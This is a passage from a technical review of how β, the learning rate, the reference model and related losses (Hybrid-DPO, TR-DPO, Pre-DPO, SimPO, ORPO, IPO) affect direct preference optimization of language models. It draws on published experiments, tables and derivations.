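| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

At β = 0.1, DPO has learned a fairly good reward, yet the policy gives the rejected response the higher probability in more than half the pairs. As β falls, the implicit reward's accuracy hardly changes, while the policy's accuracy rises steadily, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues describe a positive correlation between β and the policy's accuracy, but the correlation in their numbers is negative.

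Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, explain the gap between the two accuracies. Let $c$ be the reference's log-odds in favour of the rejected response:

$$c = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}.$$

With a margin of $m$, the trained policy's log-odds in favour of the preferred response are $m - c$. So the margin has to exceed $c$, and not just zero, before the policy ranks the pair correctly. The DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which means that the loss has to fall below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. It starts at 0.69, and the level it has to reach depends heavily on both β and the reference:

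| $c$ (nats) | Loss needed at β = 0.1 | Loss needed at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.47 |

For responses of several hundred tokens, the reference policy could plausibly assign the rejected response a log-probability 50 nats higher than the preferred one. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient falls below 0.01 just before the trained policy would rank the two correctly, so by then the pair has little effect on training. At β = 0.01, the weight at the same point is still 0.38.

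Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, with three random seeds each, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 training pairs. For Pythia 2.8B, at the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly. The hardest pairs to correct were also much longer than the easy ones.

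Length probably also explains part of the reference model's low scores. Longer responses tend to be less probable, and preferred responses are usually longer, which would account for the two reference models in the table above scoring below 50%.

On a dataset that records how annotators split on each pair, Zephyr's DPO model ranked 42% of pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues calculated that the ideal policy would have ranked at least 90% correctly at every β they tried, with a median of 99%. So the optimum of the DPO objective does rank most pairs correctly, but training stops well short of it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective is ill-suited to producing correct rankings, but their calculation points more towards the training process. The calculation is generous to the ideal policy, though. When all annotators agreed, Chen and colleagues had to replace the proportion of 1 with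 a number slightly below it to keep the ideal margin finite, and the resulting margins are still large enough to overcome almost any error in the reference.

Higher ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily make a better model. The Mistral-7B policy ranked 70% of pairs correctly at β = 0.005 and 60% at β = 0.01, but it scored almost four points lower on AlpacaEval 2 at 0.005. Chen and colleagues saw the same thing within a single training run of Pythia 2.8B. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still falling.

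Researchers suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the ability to write text that the model acquired in pretraining. Ranking accuracy can diverge from the quality of generated text because it compares only the tiny probabilities of two particular strings, not how the remaining probability is distributed among other strings.

### Which tokens change

For each token in Mistral-7B's vocabulary, Liu and colleagues also averaged the change in log-probability from the reference to the trained policy over the validation set. Token probabilities generally fell, and a small share of tokens changed far more than the others. This share grew as β decreased. Some average changes reached 10 nats, which makes a token about 22,000 times less probable.

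Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the probability of the end-of-sequence token fell the most. The model outputs this token to stop, so lowering its probability makes responses longer. At β = 0.01, Mistral-7B's responses were about 75% longer than before DPO.

A small change in the log-probability of the token that ends a response can have a large effect on length. Suppose a model stops at the end of each sentence with a probability of 20%, so that its average response has five sentences. Lowering the log-probability of stopping by 1 nat reduces the probability to 7.4% and increases the average length to between 13 and 14 sentences. A drop of only 0.56 nats would increase the average length by 75% from five sentences.

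Even in the original objective, the KL penalty does little to prevent extreme changes to the probability of a single token. If the reference policy has a 20% chance of stopping at some point, a policy that never stops there adds only −log 0.8, about 0.22 nats, to the reverse KL at that token. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that a constraint on whole sequences doesn't effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens. They suggest that these changes are part of why DPO is so sensitive to β.

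AlpacaEval adjusts its scores for length, so the longer responses can't be the whole reason the scores are better. But the adjustment comes from a statistical model of the judge's bias toward length and may not remove that bias completely.

### How quality varies with measured KL

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured each policy's quality and how far it had moved from the reference in KL, which the value of β alone doesn't show. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the dataset's human-written ones on 256 held-out posts.

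Smaller values of β led to a higher KL. As the KL grew across these runs, the win rate first rose and then fell. In RLHF, researchers call this overoptimization, where the policy keeps scoring better on a learned reward while its true quality declines. DPO's implicit reward can be wrong in the same ways, since it comes from the same sort of data. A smaller experiment with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's comparisons showed a similar pattern.

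In the runs with a small β, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the first pass through the data, then fell as the KL continued to rise. In the summarisation experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was closely related to the win rate. Liu and colleagues trained for three passes in their AlpacaEval sweep and used the validation loss to choose which checkpoint to evaluate, so their results might understate how well a very small β performs when training is stopped at the right time.

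Model size made a large difference. At the same values of β, the 1B model reached a much higher KL than the larger models, won fewer comparisons, and saw its win rate start to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the resources to test anything larger, so their results don't show whether the trend continues in models of the size that developers now train.

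To describe the curves, they borrowed a formula from earlier work on RLHF. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL. The quality $R$ is then

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants to fit. (The original notation is α and β, but that β is not the KL coefficient.) The first term makes quality rise with distance, and the logarithm eventually pulls it down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the quality is $b$ times $d$. If $a$ were three times $b$, for example, quality would peak at $d = e^2$, or a KL of about 55 nats.

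The formula had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls with the square root of the KL, but don't favor this particular equation. The equation also gives the untrained reference a win rate of zero, which can't be right, so it shouldn't be extended beyond the range of KL measured in the experiments.

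Response length again explained only part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO on the 2.8B model, the relation between KL and win rate changed, but quality still fell at high KL, possibly by more. They also measured how well response length alone predicts the log-ratio, and found that it predicts best for the 1B model and for runs with a large β. This is consistent with the finding that a small β gives longer responses. With a small β, the policy changes more in every respect, including length, but simple features such as length account for a smaller share of the change than they do with a large β.

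β strongly affects a trained model's KL distance from the reference policy, but doesn't fully determine it. In these experiments, models of different sizes ended at very different distances with the same β, and the distance kept growing during training. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that β explicitly sets the KL distance in DPO. This is true of the ideal policy for a given reward, but not of the models trained here.

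### Beta, the learning rate and the data

The learning rate also affects how far the policy moves. The summarisation experiments used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for every β and model size, so some of the differences between runs could arise because that rate suited some settings better than others.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares two runs on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and one with β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. They reached almost the same validation loss, but their KL from the reference differed by a factor of about 3 and their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by about 14 points. This gap in scores is larger than the whole effect of β in Liu and colleagues' sweep.

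The DPO loss depends only on the scaled margin, which is β times the margin, so runs with different β can have the same loss but different margins. A scaled margin of 0.3 could be a margin of 30 at β = 0.01 or 15 at β = 0.02. For the same reason, one can't choose β by picking the run with the lowest loss. If a policy has positive margins on most pairs, a larger β can lower the loss without changing the policy.

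A fairer comparison tunes the learning rate separately for each β. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tried up to four learning rates between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ for several DPO-like losses on UltraFeedback, and kept the best for each β before comparing win rate against KL. For DPO on Llama models, performance worsened steadily as the learning rate fell from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the lowest rate wasn't worth trying. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after people discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates, but these results suggest that the rate can also be too low.

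Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of different sizes from one family over a dense grid of β and learning rate values. The best learning rate changed with model size, and settings tuned on one dataset did not transfer to another. They recommend tuning for the particular model, dataset and evaluation. Liu and colleagues found that the best β also depends on the reference, rising to 1.0 when they used a stronger and suitably similar model.

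A larger β can also work better on some tasks. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), the model had to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases, with the correct label as the preferred response and the incorrect label as the rejected one. β = 0.2 worked best, although the differences were modest. This may be because the responses were so short. A chat response can reach a margin of 14 nats through small changes in the probabilities of hundreds of tokens, but with a label of about one word, the entire change has to come from one or two tokens.

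Researchers disagree about why setting β too high hurts performance. One explanation, given for the paraphrase experiment, is that the updates are too aggressive. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025), which trained a Mistral model on nursing notes about heart failure, suggests instead that a large β constrains the model too much. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations. Either could be true, because a larger β makes the gradient for a pair larger at first and smaller once the pair's margin has grown.

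The nursing experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of β. Perplexity was 14.20 at β = 0.01, 13.98 at 0.05 and 14.12 at 0.1, and these differences are small compared with the spread of about 2.9 around each figure. The significance tests compared each model with the SFT model but didn't compare the three with one another. Perplexity on reference text is also a poor measure of whether people would prefer what the model writes.

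### Published values and length normalisation

The developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 both used β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper, and this value is still a common starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) calls β = 0.1 with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ the standard choice, and uses it for variants of DPO that also learn from ratings. *LSC-DPO* uses 0.01 in its main experiments. A tenfold difference between published values is not unusual, even between papers that use the ordinary DPO loss.

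Some developers use a different loss, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, written $|y|$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\right).$$

The ordinary DPO loss sums the log-ratios of all the tokens, while the length-normalised loss averages them, so their β values can't be compared directly. If both responses have 250 tokens, a β of 5 in the length-normalised loss has the same effect as a β of 0.02 in the ordinary one.

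When the two responses differ in length, no single conversion of β between the ordinary and length-normalised losses is possible. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a 400-token preferred response by 8 nats and that of a 200-token rejected response by 4. The ordinary margin is 4 nats, and at β = 0.1 the implied probability that a labeller picks the preferred response is 60%. Both responses gained an average of 0.02 nats per token, so the length-normalised margin is zero, whatever the value of β. Dividing by length removes the advantage that a longer preferred response has under the ordinary loss when every token's log-probability rises by the same amount.

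Length normalisation also means that the loss no longer follows from the original objective. The KL divergence uses the log-ratio of the whole response, and no single KL coefficient is equivalent to dividing that log-ratio by each response's length. In the length-normalised loss, β still controls how much the model must change to fit a pair, but it is no longer the penalty per nat of KL divergence that it was in the derivation.

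*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trains OLMo 2 1B with the length-normalised loss, citing earlier results in which this loss outperformed the ordinary one and reduced length bias. Each training run lasted 1,000 steps, with 128 pairs per step. Because β and the learning rate interact, the paper sweeps them together and selects a combination by average performance on separate benchmarks, which avoids comparing losses across values of β.

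The spread of lengths in a dataset can matter as much as the average. With a length-normalised β of 5, the effective β is 0.05 for a pair of 100-token responses and 0.005 for a pair of 1,000-token responses. In Liu and colleagues' sweep with the ordinary loss, Tulu-2-7B improved on its reference at a β of 0.05 but produced degenerate text at 0.005.

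## Which model should be the reference, and can DPO do without one?

In DPO, the reference is usually the model that training starts from, but it can be any model that assigns log-probabilities to both responses. Stronger models, copies that follow the policy during training, and policies already trained on the same pairs have each beaten the usual choice in some experiments. In a controlled comparison, deleting the reference and changing nothing else gave lower scores and much longer responses. Methods that replace the reference with something else, such as SimPO, do about as well as DPO and sometimes better.

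### The starting odds of a pair

The margin is $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$, where $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ are the policy's and the reference's log-odds in favour of the preferred response. DPO therefore measures improvement relative to the reference's odds.

Suppose the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −57 and the rejected one −52. Its log-odds are −5, which makes the rejected response about 150 times as probable. How strongly this pair still affects training depends on the reference:

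| Reference log-odds | Margin | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 0 | −5 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 10 | −15 | 1.000 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The policy is equally wrong in all three rows, but at β = 1 the pair in the top row counts as solved because the reference was even more wrong. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. It affects what they call pessimistic pairs, where the reference favours the rejected response. A better reference doesn't remove many of these pairs. About 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were still pessimistic under a Llama 3 8B model that had already been through preference training.

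Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, ignores the reference on pessimistic pairs and keeps it on the rest. It replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss with $\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so the pair in the top row gets the weight in the middle row.

In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO from the same SFT model, with the same learning rate and β = 0.01. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 24.3 with DPO and 28.8 with Hybrid-DPO. The share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. They also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across their benchmarks, but for a version of Hybrid-DPO that also uses a stronger reference and requires 10 extra nats of margin on every pair. That version's AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama 3 8B was 34.7.

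Premature satisfaction explains these gains less well than it seems to. The problem is severe at β = 1, but the clean test used β = 0.01, where clipping raises the weight in the example only from 0.49 to 0.51. Even if the reference log-odds were −50 and the policy's were −1, the weight would rise only from 0.38 to 0.50. Either modest changes in weight have a large effect over a full training run, or something else contributes to the gains.

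Clipping also breaks the link with the KL penalty. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer $y_1$, the reference's log-odds for $y_1$ are −3, and β = 1. The DPO optimum still favours $y_2$ by 5 to 1. Hybrid-DPO clips the reference when the label favours $y_1$ but not when it favours $y_2$, which moves the optimum to about 3 to 1 in favour of $y_1$. No single reference policy corresponds to both the clipped and unclipped values. Many people would prefer the second result, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify the error when the reference is right and the label is wrong.

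A less abrupt option is to give the reference its own coefficient, ρ:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta - \rho\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Setting ρ = β gives DPO, and ρ = 0 removes the reference. In between, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\rho/\beta}e^{r/\beta}$, so ρ controls how sharp the reference is. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho argues for this form because two references can rank every response in the same order and still set very different margins. Cho also argues that DPO learns mainly from pairs that the reference already ranks correctly, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO corrects few of the pairs that the reference ranks incorrectly. Cho further claims that a policy initialised at the reference has almost nothing to learn. This is true of the hinge loss in Cho's analysis, which is zero at the start, but not of the DPO loss.

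### A stronger model as the reference

Liu and colleagues kept the same two starting models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, and changed only the reference. One replacement was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2. The other was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. Each row gives the scores for one pairing, and the last column gives the trained model's best score with itself as the reference:

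| Trained model | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 | Itself as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-Instruct | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 | 16.25 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama 3 | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 | 16.25 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Mistral-Instruct | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate | 10.46 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Llama 3 | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 | 10.46 |

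Mistral-7B gained 4 points from the Mistral-Instruct reference, which is more than sampling error would easily explain. Tulu-2-7B with the same reference never regained its pre-DPO score of 8.50. In the two pairings where the stronger reference gave a higher score, the best β was 1, about 50 to 100 times the best value with the usual reference.

The larger β makes sense when the policy and the reference are different models, because margins then aren't zero at the start. Suppose the reference's log-odds on a pair are 30 and the policy's are 0. The initial weight is 0.57 at β = 0.01 and almost 1 at β = 1. If the policy's log-odds are instead 30 nats higher than the reference's, the weight at β = 1 is almost zero. A large β therefore concentrates training on pairs where the policy has lower log-odds than the reference, and training largely ignores the rest. This resembles distillation, in which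 a model learns to copy a better one. The original objective also supports this comparison, since a large β pulls the ideal policy towards the reference, which is the better model here.

If this is what happens, the reference may also limit what training can achieve. Mistral-7B's best score was 20.25, no better than the 20.55 of its reference, Mistral-Instruct. Anyone who has Mistral-Instruct could use it as is, or start training from it.

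Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained, probably through a shared architecture or shared pretraining data. Mistral-7B and Mistral-Instruct come from the same base model, and Tulu-2-7B comes from Llama 2, which is related to Llama 3. The two pairings that crossed the Mistral and Llama families scored poorly at β = 1, which is consistent with this explanation.

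But it rests on four pairings, with no measurement of similarity. They considered measuring the KL divergence between the models but expected the estimates to be too noisy. Llama-3-70B has a different tokenizer from Tulu-2-7B and ten times as many parameters, so the two aren't especially similar. Using it as the reference improved Tulu-2-7B by 0.7 points, which is within sampling error. The only clear success is Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct, and one success isn't enough to tell whether the gain came from similarity or from other properties of that reference.

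### A reference that follows the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during training. They call the method TR-DPO, after trust region methods, which optimise within a limited distance of the current point and then move that point. It has two versions. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every fixed number of steps. A soft update moves the reference part of the way after every step:

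$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

A hard update resets every margin to zero and every weight to one half. In the earlier example, the reference log-odds would rise from −10 to −5, and a pair that had counted as solved would affect training again.

The updates also let the policy move further from the original model. If training reached the ideal policy between hard updates, each stage would multiply the current policy by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $n$ stages the result would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{nr/\beta}$, the ideal policy for the original reference with a penalty of β/n. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this and argue that moving away from the SFT model isn't bad in itself if quality improves.

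On Llama 3 8B, TR-DPO's reported length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score is 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates every 32 steps, against 18.2 for DPO. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the scores are 43.5 and 42.8, against 40.3 for DPO. The DPO scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO, not from new runs. Yuan and colleagues also compared TR-DPO with DPO and found a gap of 7.5 points on Llama 3 8B (31.8 against 24.3) but only 2.3 on Mistral 7B.

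Results on Pythia models, based on GPT-4's comparisons of 500 pairs of outputs, are less consistent. With soft updates, the 6.9B model lost to DPO more often than it won on both dialogue and summarisation. With hard updates every 512 steps, it won 49.4% of the summarisation comparisons and lost 41.0%. That run used about 73,000 training pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 570 steps, so the reference changed only once, about 60 steps before the end. So late a change probably had little effect, and the gap between wins and losses is only about two standard errors.

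The settings matter a lot too. On Llama 3 8B, α = 0.1 and α = 0.2 scored below DPO, while α = 0.8 scored highest. On Pythia 2.8B, hard updates every 64 steps won 29.6% of comparisons and lost 51.0%. Training became unstable at α = 0.9 or when hard updates were more frequent than every 16 steps.

It isn't clear why soft updates work. If the policy's parameters change at a steady rate, the reference trails the policy by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps, or two thirds of a step at α = 0.6. Margins against such a recent copy are close to zero, so every pair has a weight of about one half throughout training. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) also note in *Pre-DPO* that frequent updates make the pair weights more uniform. Yet Rafailov and colleagues blamed uniform weights for the degenerate text of their unweighted baseline. The lag also can't easily explain the effect of α, because it is short at both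 α = 0.1 (nine steps) and α = 0.8 (a quarter of a step), but the score rose from 17.2 to 27.3.

The best evidence that a moving reference does more than weaken the penalty comes from runs matched on KL. On Pythia 2.8B, TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended about as far from the SFT model as DPO did at β = 0.01, and GPT-4 rated its responses higher on qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The ratings covered 150 deliberately provocative prompts, so they may not extend to ordinary use. TR-DPO adds only 3 to 4% to training time, but it rules out computing the reference log-probabilities in advance.

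### A reference that has already seen the pairs

Pan and colleagues train twice on the same data. They first run ordinary DPO or SimPO. Then they train the original SFT model again with DPO, using the model from the first run as a fixed reference, which they call the guiding reference.

If the first run gave a pair a margin of $m$, the pair starts the second run with a weight of $\sigma(\beta m)$. At β = 0.05, a margin of 20 gives a weight of 0.73 and a margin of −10 gives 0.38. So the second run initially gives more weight to pairs the first run learned and less to pairs it moved in the wrong direction, which may be mislabelled or too difficult.

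The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. The base models went through SFT first, and the instruct models are the developers' own.

| Model | DPO | Second run, DPO as reference | SimPO | Second run, SimPO as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
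| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Every score rose, by 2.5 points on average. Extra training doesn't account for this. Two passes of ordinary DPO, which take as much training as the two runs, scored 11.0 and 35.2 on the Llama models, below the 12.5 and 39.3 of the guided runs. Another experiment split UltraFeedback in half to test whether the guide must be trained on the same pairs as the model it guides. On one half, a guide trained on that half raised the score from 11.6 to 13.9, and a guide trained on the other half raised it to 12.9. On the other half, neither guide made a noticeable difference.

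The second run usually needed a larger β. For the Qwen base model it was 0.2, against 0.005 in the first run. In theory, these two runs together have almost the same target as the first run alone. If the guide were the ideal policy at $\beta_1$, then the ideal policy of a second run at $\beta_2$ would be

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_1}\,e^{r/\beta_2},$$

up to rescaling. This corresponds to a single penalty β with $1/\beta = 1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2$, here about 0.0049. The gain therefore probably comes from the weights during training and not from a different optimum.

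Liu and colleagues had tried the same idea on Mistral-7B, with a smaller gain. With a guide that scored 16.24, the trained model scored 16.75 at the best β, which was again 1. Models trained with the other four values of β scored below the guide.

Pre-DPO and Hybrid-DPO rest on conflicting reasoning. Hybrid-DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels the reference contradicts, while Pre-DPO gives less weight to pairs that the first run failed to learn. These two groups probably overlap. Both methods still beat DPO by a few points, which suggests that neither explanation is complete.

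### Removing the reference

A reference that gives every response the same probability has log-odds of zero on every pair, so it drops out of the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big).$$

Removing the reference is thus the same as using a uniform one. To see what that does to the original objective, suppose there are $N$ possible responses up to some maximum length, and let $u$ be the uniform distribution over them. Then

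$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|u) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta\log N,$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The last term is constant, so the penalty on divergence becomes a bonus for entropy. This is the objective that Xiao and colleagues tried with β = 1, under which only the reward favours fluent text. Liu and colleagues prove the equivalence by repeating the DPO derivation with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty.

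Mistral-7B scored 7.57 on AlpacaEval 2 before training. With each loss at its best β, training raised the score to 16.25 with DPO and 12.84 without the reference. The model trained without the reference wrote responses about twice as long as the DPO model's.

The reference normally cancels most of the effect of length. Suppose the preferred response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and the SFT model gives every token a log-probability of −1. The log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are −200. DPO subtracts the reference's −200, so training starts from a margin of zero. Without the reference, the policy has to raise the log-odds by 200 nats before it ranks the pair correctly. Preferred responses tend to be longer, so many of the pairs with the largest weights then push the model towards longer responses.

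A third loss in the same experiment supports this explanation. Its reference was the probability the SFT model assigns to the response without the prompt. This probability doesn't reflect whether the response answers the question, but it still cancels most of the effect of length. The resulting model scored 13.63, and its responses were only 8% longer than the DPO model's.

The best β without a reference was 100. Liu and colleagues think that a large entropy bonus helps to prevent degeneration. But the loss never measures entropy, so there may be a simpler reason. At β = 100, a pair's weight is almost 1 while the policy ranks it wrongly and almost 0 once the preferred response is ahead by 0.05 nats. Each pair therefore has little effect on training once it is ranked correctly by that small margin, which limits how far the policy moves.

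### What SimPO and ORPO use instead

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) removes the reference and, like the length-normalised DPO loss, averages over tokens. Write $a_\theta(x,y)$ for the average log-probability per token of a response. With a constant target γ, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a_\theta(x,y_w) - a_\theta(x,y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big).$$

In the example with 400 and 200 tokens, both averages are −1, so the difference in length no longer matters. Cho describes SimPO as setting the reference's coefficient to zero and replacing the reference's margin, which varies from pair to pair, with a constant. For the Llama 3.2 base model, Pan and colleagues found that β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2 worked best. With these values, the expression inside σ is zero when the preferred response's average log-probability is 0.48 nats per token higher than the rejected response's, which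 makes its typical token about 1.6 times as probable.

The SimPO loss does not use the starting model, so only the initial weights, a low learning rate and a short training run keep the policy near it. Pan and colleagues cite a greater risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before training.

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) uses an SFT term to keep the model close to good text. As Raheja and Pochhi describe it, the loss adds the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response to a term that contrasts the odds of the two responses, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The SFT term directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, which DPO doesn't do, and lets ORPO combine SFT and preference training in a single stage.

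### Comparisons after tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* compares these losses after tuning each one. ORPO in its original single-stage form did worse than DPO, but it matched DPO when given a separate SFT stage and a coefficient like β. Performance depended more on whether a loss compared the two responses directly or scored each one separately than on whether its reward used a reference.

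An earlier lead for ORPO over DPO also depended on how DPO was tuned. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of Zephyr, which used DPO at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues reached 16.25 with DPO in a comparable setting by lowering β to 0.01. This puts DPO ahead, but a gap of about 1.5 points is too small to show that it is better.

Pan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points on the two base models but lost by 2.5 and 0.5 points on the two instruct models. They suggest that the training data explain the difference. The base models trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, in which the two responses differed in length by an average of 47% of the longer one. The instruct models trained on pairs of their own responses, which differed by 22 to 30%, so SimPO's division by length had less of a length difference to correct.

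The search over β may also have disadvantaged DPO on the base models. The best value for both models was 0.005, the smallest that Pan and colleagues tried, so a smaller one might have narrowed the gap.

Yuan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for instruct models as well, by 5.1 points with Llama 3 8B and 3.3 with Mistral 7B. They tried only two values of β for DPO, 0.01 and 0.1, and chose between settings by validation loss, which is a poor way to compare values of β. In their tests of other abilities, removing the reference didn't consistently cause more forgetting. On grade-school math, the instruct version of Llama 3 fell from 74.8 to 73.5 with DPO and to 71.3 with SimPO, while the base version of Mistral 7B fell from 34.6 to 31.5 with DPO but rose to 35.0 with SimPO.

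## Why does beta stop limiting the policy when one response always wins?

When every labeller prefers the same response, the log-odds of their choice are infinite, and so is the best DPO margin for any β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use this case to argue that DPO can ignore the reference policy entirely. They propose IPO, a loss that gives each labelled pair a finite target.

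### An infinite reward against a finite penalty

The original objective has the same problem. Suppose the reference gives each of two responses a probability of one half, and the first always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between them is infinite. Dropping the second response adds only log 2, about 0.69 nats, to the KL. Even at β = 100, the penalty is only about 69 units of reward, so the optimal policy never produces the second response.

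This matters even though few people want a response that always loses, because small samples can make uncertain preferences look certain. If 80% of labellers would prefer $y_1$, three labels are unanimous 52% of the time and five labels 33% of the time. UltraFeedback, like many preference datasets, has one verdict per pair, so every pair looks like a certain win. On an 80/20 pair, a single label favours the less popular response 20% of the time, and the loss on that pair is then lowest when the more popular response has zero probability.

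RLHF fits the Bradley–Terry model to the same labels, so in principle its reward gaps should become infinite too. Azar and colleagues observe that in practice reward models underfit, partly because developers regularise them, and that this keeps the rewards finite. If the reward gap is fixed at 5 before the policy trains, the ideal margin is 5 nats at β = 1 and 50 nats at β = 0.1, so β still limits the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

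### How IPO gets a finite target

Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective, called ΨPO. The policy draws a response $y$, a fixed sampling distribution μ draws a rival $y'$, and a function Ψ converts the probability that $y$ wins into a reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(P(y\succ y'))\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the reward is $r(x,y)$ minus a constant, which recovers the objective of RLHF and DPO. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.6% then adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 73%, and raising it to 100% adds an infinite amount.

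IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) sets Ψ(q) = q, so the reward is the win rate itself. Write $v(y)$ for the average win rate of $y$ against rivals drawn from μ. The formula for the ideal policy then gives a margin between two responses of

$$m = \frac{v(y)-v(y')}{\beta}.$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this margin can't exceed 1/β.

Training needs a loss that uses labels, because nobody knows $v$. Azar and colleagues prove that one can replace the difference in win rates with a single label, 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost, without changing which policy minimises the squared error. The proof requires that both responses come independently from μ. Each labelled pair then counts twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the error is $(m - 1/\beta)^2$. With the rejected response first, the label is 0, the margin changes sign, and the error is $m^2$.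 Adding the two and completing the square gives

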